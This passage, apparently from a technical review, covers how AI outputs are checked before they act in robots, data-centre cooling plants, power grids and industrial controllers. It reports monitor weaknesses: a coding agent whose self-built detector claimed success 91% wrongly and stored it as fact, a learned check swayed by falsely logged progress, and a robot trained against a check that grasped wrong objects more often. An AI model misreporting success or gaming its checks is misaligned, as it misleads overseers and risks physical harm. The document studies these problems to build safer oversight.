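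The judges did well when success was obvious from where an object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on a set of precise assembly tasks. The deciding evidence may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the relevant area corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, raising the best model's score by 2.3 points. Force sensors might help more, but Navasardyan and colleagues did not test them.

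Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports that its detector was 90% accurate in one simulated environment, on data like its training data. A detector from the same project scored 0.50 on FailBench. A developer who tests a detector only on data like its training data can therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

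Combining judges helped very little. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, while the best single judge scored 0.76 in the same comparison. The majority vote scored only 0.55 on the assembly tasks.

Li and colleagues find that, where studies report the direction of the errors, learned judges tend to mistake failures for successes. These errors can compound if a robot learns from the judgments. In one test they cite, a coding agent built its own success detector from 16 attempts. The detector reported success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time, and the agent stored the detector's results as facts.

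False alarms also cause needless resets. According to another study that Li and colleagues cite, these resets would outweigh the benefits of even a detector that caught every failure instantly if it raised false alarms on more than 2–3% of attempts. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than never intervening.

### Traces, simulators and formal checks

Li and colleagues also assess other kinds of evidence. Each one supports a different claim about a robot's program.

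| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, a record of each command and its result | Which step failed, and with what inputs | Whether the outcome was acceptable |
| Simulation | How the program behaves in the modelled world | Differences between the model and reality |
| Formal check | Whether the program meets written conditions | Wrong conditions, wrong sensor readings |

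A trace is mainly useful for repairs, because the programmer can use it to go straight to the step that failed. In one case, a trace showed that a robot's planning had failed because its destination was too close to a table. But a trace can look the same whether a robot sets a pot flat on a stove burner or leaves it tilting over the edge.

Programs that succeed in simulation often succeed on a real robot too, but researchers rarely measure how often. In one study, programs that had solved 10 tasks in simulation solved 8 of them on a real robot. In another, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Both studies used simulations built to match the real scenes, so a generic simulator may predict real performance less well. The code that checks whether a simulated task succeeded can also be wrong. An audit of seven robot benchmarks found 22 bugs, one of which counted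 a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin.

Formal checks give precise answers, but a language model may misstate the problem being checked. When GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language, a planner could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. Engineers can write small, stable rules themselves, such as speed limits and workspace boundaries, which are also the easiest to enforce.

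A robot can also complete a task unsafely, for example by knocking a glass off the counter before putting the pot on the burner. On the SafeVLA-Bench benchmark, learned controllers that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18–28% of attempts.

### Hazards that no rule describes

Supporters of learned checks argue that nobody can list every way a household task might go wrong. A rule against carrying knives towards people would block a request for help with cooking, while a rule that allowed it in kitchens would still allow it during a quarrel. A language model can take such details into account, and SafeGate and RoboGuard both depend on one to recognise hazards.

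A system called LEASH provides some evidence that checking a robot's actions beforehand can reduce harm. A separate model reviews the request, then each action, and checks again whenever the robot is about to open its gripper or pour something. On 92 simulated tasks, with a person reviewing every run, LEASH reduced the share of harmful runs from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra and from 61.2% to 12.7% for GPT-6 Luna. The robots also completed more tasks safely.

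A learned check may miss the same errors as the planner, and its error rate can change when the robot moves to a new place. Other text that the check reads can also mislead it. In one experiment, falsely logging that the robot was making progress changed many correct verdicts to wrong ones, although a one-line warning removed most of the effect. Training a robot to satisfy a learned check is riskier. In another study, this training raised task success by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the share of attempts with the wrong object by 10.9 points.

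The two approaches can work together if the learned check can only add restrictions. The check can stop a robot from handing a child hot coffee, but it cannot raise a speed limit or shorten the stopping distance. If it makes a mistake, the fixed limits still apply. Developers should also write a fixed rule wherever they can, even if the planner usually produces safe plans. In 110 simulated drone trials designed to break a boundary rule, the language model declined 48 commands, fixed code blocked the other 62, and no drone left the permitted area.

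## Cooling plants and power grids: set-points that a second system must accept

A data centre's cooling plant has to keep running because the servers go on producing heat, and a power grid has to meet demand at every moment. Neither can stop after rejecting a plan, as a robot usually can. Both already have conventional control systems that can run them without AI. These systems can reject a learned model's value and use their own instead.

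### What a set-point is

A *set-point* is a controller's target value, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. In a large cooling plant, machines called chillers cool water, pumps send it around the building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. If a chiller's set-point is 45 °F (7 °C), its controller adjusts the machine until the water leaves at about that temperature.

Fixed rules, which engineers call the *sequence of operations*, normally determine the set-points and when equipment switches on. They keep the building cool but waste some energy, because the best combination of settings depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. Running the cooling towers harder, for example, uses more power in the towers but less in the chillers. A learned model can search for better combinations and send new values every few minutes. That leaves time for software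 to check each value, though not for a person to review them all.

### Google's data centres in 2018

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which the operators reviewed and entered themselves. The operators found this too much work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a successor that sent its values straight to the plant. Every five minutes, it went through these steps:

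1. Software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded actions if it had low confidence in them.
4. It chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that also met a list of safety constraints written by the operators.
5. The data centre's local control system checked that action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

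If the AI broke a constraint, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state, and operators could take back control at any time. The plant then ran on its ordinary rules. The handover was gradual to avoid a sudden change in the equipment.

The local check protects against a bug in the cloud software or a command corrupted on the way, much as a check on the final file does in radiotherapy. It helps less against a faulty sensor, because if both checks use a thermometer that reads too low, both will accept a plant that is too warm.

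Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when the system started nine months earlier. Google measured these savings against the plants' performance before AI control, so other changes since then may explain part of the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy in 2016 drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

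### A trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from a later trial, which tested a learned controller with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. In reinforcement learning, software learns from results which actions earn the most reward, in this case for using less energy. The controller ran the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

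The learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the complex.

Alternating the two controllers by day is a fairer test than comparing one year with another, because both faced similar weather. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the controller saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, and the trials took place between the cool and warm seasons, so savings in midsummer could be smaller.

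The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, such as keeping a chiller's set-point between 40 and 52 °F. Fixed code can enforce these with certainty. Another 24 constraints applied to the results of those actions, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building. These are harder to enforce because the software has to predict what an action will do.

Ten neural networks made the predictions. For a constraint with an upper limit, the controller kept an action only if

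average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit.

If the limit is 45 °F and the networks' average prediction is 44.4 °F, an action passes when the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.4 °F but fails when it is 0.8 °F. The controller therefore stays farther from the limit when the predictions differ more. But the networks all had the same design and learned from the same data, so they could all make the same wrong prediction, like the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs.

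The controller handed the plant back to Trane's rules if no action passed or if the controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Someone then had to flip a switch to restart AI control, which gave staff a chance to look for the cause. The alternating days also kept the fallback controller in regular use, which matters because a fallback that has not run for a year may have faults.

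Writing the constraints took a lot of work. The building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list every one in advance. Some constraints conflicted, which left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own rules violated them. The team found many of these problems by comparing the learned controller's actions with those the rules produced, and then relaxed the constraints.

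### Testing each new version of the model

The team retrained the networks every day with the latest data. Early versions predicted energy use well on average but were useless for comparing actions, because their predictions didn't depend on the set-points they were supposed to help choose. Trane's rules had left many set-points unchanged in the historical data, so the networks could make good predictions from the weather and load alone.

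Luo and colleagues tested the model by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. This revealed a fault that the usual measure of accuracy had missed. For instance, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a load of about 700 kW, but less at about 2,800 kW. The team checked a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to release a new model. The test was only partly independent because some of the expected effects came from the same historical data.

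### Sensors that drift

The buildings' sensors had many faults. Some readings were stuck at one value, some jumped suddenly, and some were in different units from the constraints. The same kind of unit mismatch led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but people found others only by watching the controller closely.

Thermometers also drifted out of calibration. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared supply pipe should show nearly the same temperature. Comparing them is a convenient test, although it does not show which thermometer is wrong.

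In one case, the learned controller adjusted to a chiller thermometer that read 2 °F higher than the one in the supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. A set-point of 45 °F therefore produced a reading of 43 °F in the pipe. The controller learned that it could raise the set-point to 47 °F, which saved energy and brought the pipe's reading to 45 °F.

Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe's thermometer was right. If that thermometer was reading 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F, and the constraint could not reveal the violation because it used the same thermometer. Recalibrating the chiller's thermometer can also cause trouble, because a set-point of 47 °F will then produce water at 47 °F until the model learns about the change. So staff should hand control back to the ordinary rules before they recalibrate a sensor that the model uses.

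### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trial with Trane as two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread deployment. Learned control has since spread in data centres, but most published results come from companies with a vested interest in them.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, in which a learned model sets how much air the supply fans deliver. Meta trained the model on a physics simulator of the building instead of letting it experiment on working servers. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, but it gives figures only for the pilot.

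Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller in a commercial data centre in China. The controller learned from past operating records, without a simulator, and set the fans and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the server rooms. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all 11. The researchers observed no breach of a safety limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation.

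In one room, the cooling units' energy use fell from about 4.3% of the servers' energy use to 3.4%, a saving of 21%, but this compares a day in November with one in May. The controller also tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, and the savings figure leaves out any extra energy needed to chill that water.

Liquid-cooled AI servers leave cooling systems less time to react, because thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra sells a learned controller that predicts heat from the servers' power consumption before the coolant warms up (Phaidra, 2026). Phaidra's chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote the 2018 account of Google's system. The company says the cloud provider CoreWeave is extending the controller across its liquid-cooled data centres.

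Phaidra also proposes running the coolant warmer, since the learned controller keeps its temperature steadier. This would save energy but could weaken the fallback. The ordinary controller reacts minutes later, and operators normally keep the coolant extra cold to allow for that delay. If the AI failed while the coolant was warm, the ordinary controller might respond too late to prevent overheating, and the chips would have to slow down to avoid damage. A fallback needs to take over early enough to work, just as a control barrier function makes a robot brake while it still has room to stop.

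The results are hard to compare because each percentage refers to a different quantity:

| Setting | Reported result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres, 2018 | About 30% less cooling energy | The operator |
| Campus and commercial complex | 9% and 13% less energy in the chiller plant | The developers and the control supplier |
| Data-centre pilot, from 2021 | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | The operator |
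| Chinese data centre, 2024 | 14–21% less energy in the air-cooling units, relative to the servers' use | University researchers and a company that helped fund the work |
| Liquid-cooled AI servers, 2026 | Temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller | The vendor |
| Courthouse in Las Vegas, 2026 | 4.3% less energy in the whole building | A government agency and a national laboratory |

The courthouse result comes from the General Services Administration's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026). The agency, which manages US government buildings, tested commercial software that predicts demand with machine learning and then applies fixed rules. The building was already efficient, which partly explains the small saving. Early in the test, a set-point for duct air pressure was too low, so less air reached the rooms, people complained that the rooms felt muggy, and staff had to override the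 software. Complaints about heat and cold rose during the study, and the maintenance team eventually asked for the software to be disabled. A higher minimum pressure would have prevented the first problem, but setting it requires knowing how much pressure the courtrooms need.

Operators can find such problems more safely by introducing AI control in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes testing a controller in simulation, then with real control hardware, and then in shadow mode at a working data centre, before letting it run part of the plant.

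### Generator outputs and the power-flow check

Grid operators decide how much each power station should produce. The *optimal power flow* problem is to find the cheapest outputs that meet demand without overloading a line or pushing a voltage outside its limits. Conventional optimisers can solve it, but wind and solar power create many more possible conditions to examine. According to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025), a learned model can evaluate thousands of conditions in the time a conventional optimiser takes for one.

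A *power-flow calculation* can check the model's proposal. Power divides among the lines according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot simply choose which line carries it. The software therefore takes the proposed outputs and the demand at each *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect, and finds the voltages at which the power entering every bus equals the power leaving it. It then calculates the current in each line from these voltages and compares it with the line's limit.

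This calculation uses physics, so it does not share the neural network's learned errors. But it normally uses the same demand forecast and grid map as the network. If the map shows a line as connected when it is not, the calculated flows will be wrong, and the check may accept a dangerous proposal.

### Surviving the loss of one component

Operators also generally require a grid to keep working within its limits after suddenly losing any one major component, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call this the N−1 rule.

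Suppose two equal lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect a power station to a city, and a model outputs a set-point of 160 MW for the total transfer. The set-point passes the ordinary power-flow check because each line carries 80 MW. It fails the N−1 check because, if one line fails, the other has to carry all 160 MW, 60 MW over its limit. The two lines can safely carry only 100 MW together, so generators on the city's side have to supply the other 60 MW, even if they cost more to run.

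The software repeats the power-flow calculation with each component removed in turn, so a grid with 500 components needs 500 extra calculations for every proposal. Some lines can exceed their normal limit for a short time. An operator might accept the proposal if each line in the example could carry 160 MW for 15 minutes and there was a reliable way to reduce the flow within that time.

### Bounding a neural network's worst error

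A power-flow calculation checks one proposal at a time. *Formal verification* can establish how badly a neural network could break a limit across all inputs in a chosen range, such as every combination of demand between 80% and 120% of normal. Testing can't do this, because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

Many neural networks consist of simple units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. In a very small network, let *x* be the demand, between 40 and 60 MW, and let

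*a* = max(0, *x* − 50), *b* = max(0, 50 − *x*), and generator output = 50 + *a* + *b*.

Both *a* and *b* can range from 0 to 10. Adding their largest values gives a maximum output of 70 MW. The true maximum is 60 MW, because *a* and *b* cannot both be 10 for the same demand. If the generator's limit is 65 MW, the network is safe, but this rough bound fails to prove it.

A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the input. Over this range, *a* is never more than (*x* − 40)/2 and *b* is never more than (60 − *x*)/2. These bounds always add up to 10, so the output cannot exceed 60 MW, and the proof succeeds. Giraud and colleagues use linear bounds of this kind, which are fast enough to recalculate during training.

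Another method is to describe each unit in the neural network as either on or off and have an optimiser search for the worst case. This can give an exact answer, but each added unit can double the number of combinations. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used such a method on test grids with up to 300 buses. The guaranteed limits on error were up to ten times as large as the worst errors found by conventional methods. The worst cases occurred at the edges of the range of training inputs, and training the network on a wider range than it would face in use reduced these errors.

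Giraud and colleagues worked with test grids of 57 to 793 buses. During training, they penalised the neural network for its worst possible violation of operating limits as well as its errors on individual examples. They report substantially smaller worst-case violations with little loss of accuracy, and describe their work as the first to verify every operating limit for networks on grids this large. Verifying a limit may only establish how far the network could exceed it, so a small violation may still be possible. The test grids were also smaller than large real grids, which have many thousands of buses.

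They compared two designs:

| | Network that predicts generator settings | Network that predicts the voltage at every bus |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limits can be checked | Software must solve the power-flow equations | Direct formulas give the flows |
| Balance of supply and demand | Exact if the power-flow calculation succeeds | May be slightly wrong |
| Formal verification | Difficult, because the solver works by repeated approximation | Easier, because each line's limit depends only on the voltages at its two ends |

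The design that is easier to verify can therefore propose voltages that do not quite meet demand. Giraud and colleagues accept a total imbalance of up to 1%. In that total, 10 MW too much at one bus cancels 10 MW too little at another, so they also report the average error at each bus.

The proofs apply to the limits in the optimisation problem, which describe the grid with all its lines in service. A neural network that met all of these limits could still output the 160 MW transfer in the example, so an operator would need the N−1 check before using its values.

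### Repairing an unsafe proposal

If a proposal fails, operators can use a conventional optimiser to look for the smallest change that satisfies all the limits, such as moving 60 MW of production from the distant power station to the city. The result may cost more than the best possible plan, and the software has to repeat the power-flow and N−1 checks on the changed values.

An ordinary optimiser can also use the network's proposal as a starting point, which is one of the existing approaches that Giraud and colleagues list. A bad starting point may make the optimiser slower or lead it to a more expensive solution, but the optimiser still enforces the limits it was given. If it finds no solution in time, the operator can fall back on a plan prepared by conventional software. Keeping the previous outputs is less safe on a grid than in a cooling plant, because demand may already have changed.

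### Programs for industrial controllers

Language models have also begun to write the programs that control equipment in factories and other plants. These programs run on *programmable logic controllers*, rugged computers that read sensors and update switches, valves and motors many times a second. A program may be used for years, so engineers can take much longer to check it than to check one set-point.

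A compiler can catch a misspelled variable or an invalid instruction. A formal check can then test whether the program satisfies a written property in every state the check covers. Engineers can also connect the program to a simulated plant. Li and colleagues note that a model of the equipment can replace physical trials where those are not permitted.

Engineers can easily choose a safety property that still allows dangerous behavior. For a valve that fills a tank, an obvious property is that the valve must be closed whenever the tank is full. A program that never opens the valve satisfies this property but leaves the tank empty, which is also dangerous if the tank supplies cooling water. Engineers therefore need another property, for example that the valve must open within ten seconds when the level is low and nothing forbids filling.

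Even a program that satisfies both properties can fail if the valve sticks, because the properties may describe only the command to the valve, not its actual position. Tests on a simulated plant will also miss this fault if the simulated valve always moves as commanded. Engineers can add a sensor for the valve's position, include a stuck valve in the simulation, and require the program to stop the pump if the valve does not close in time.
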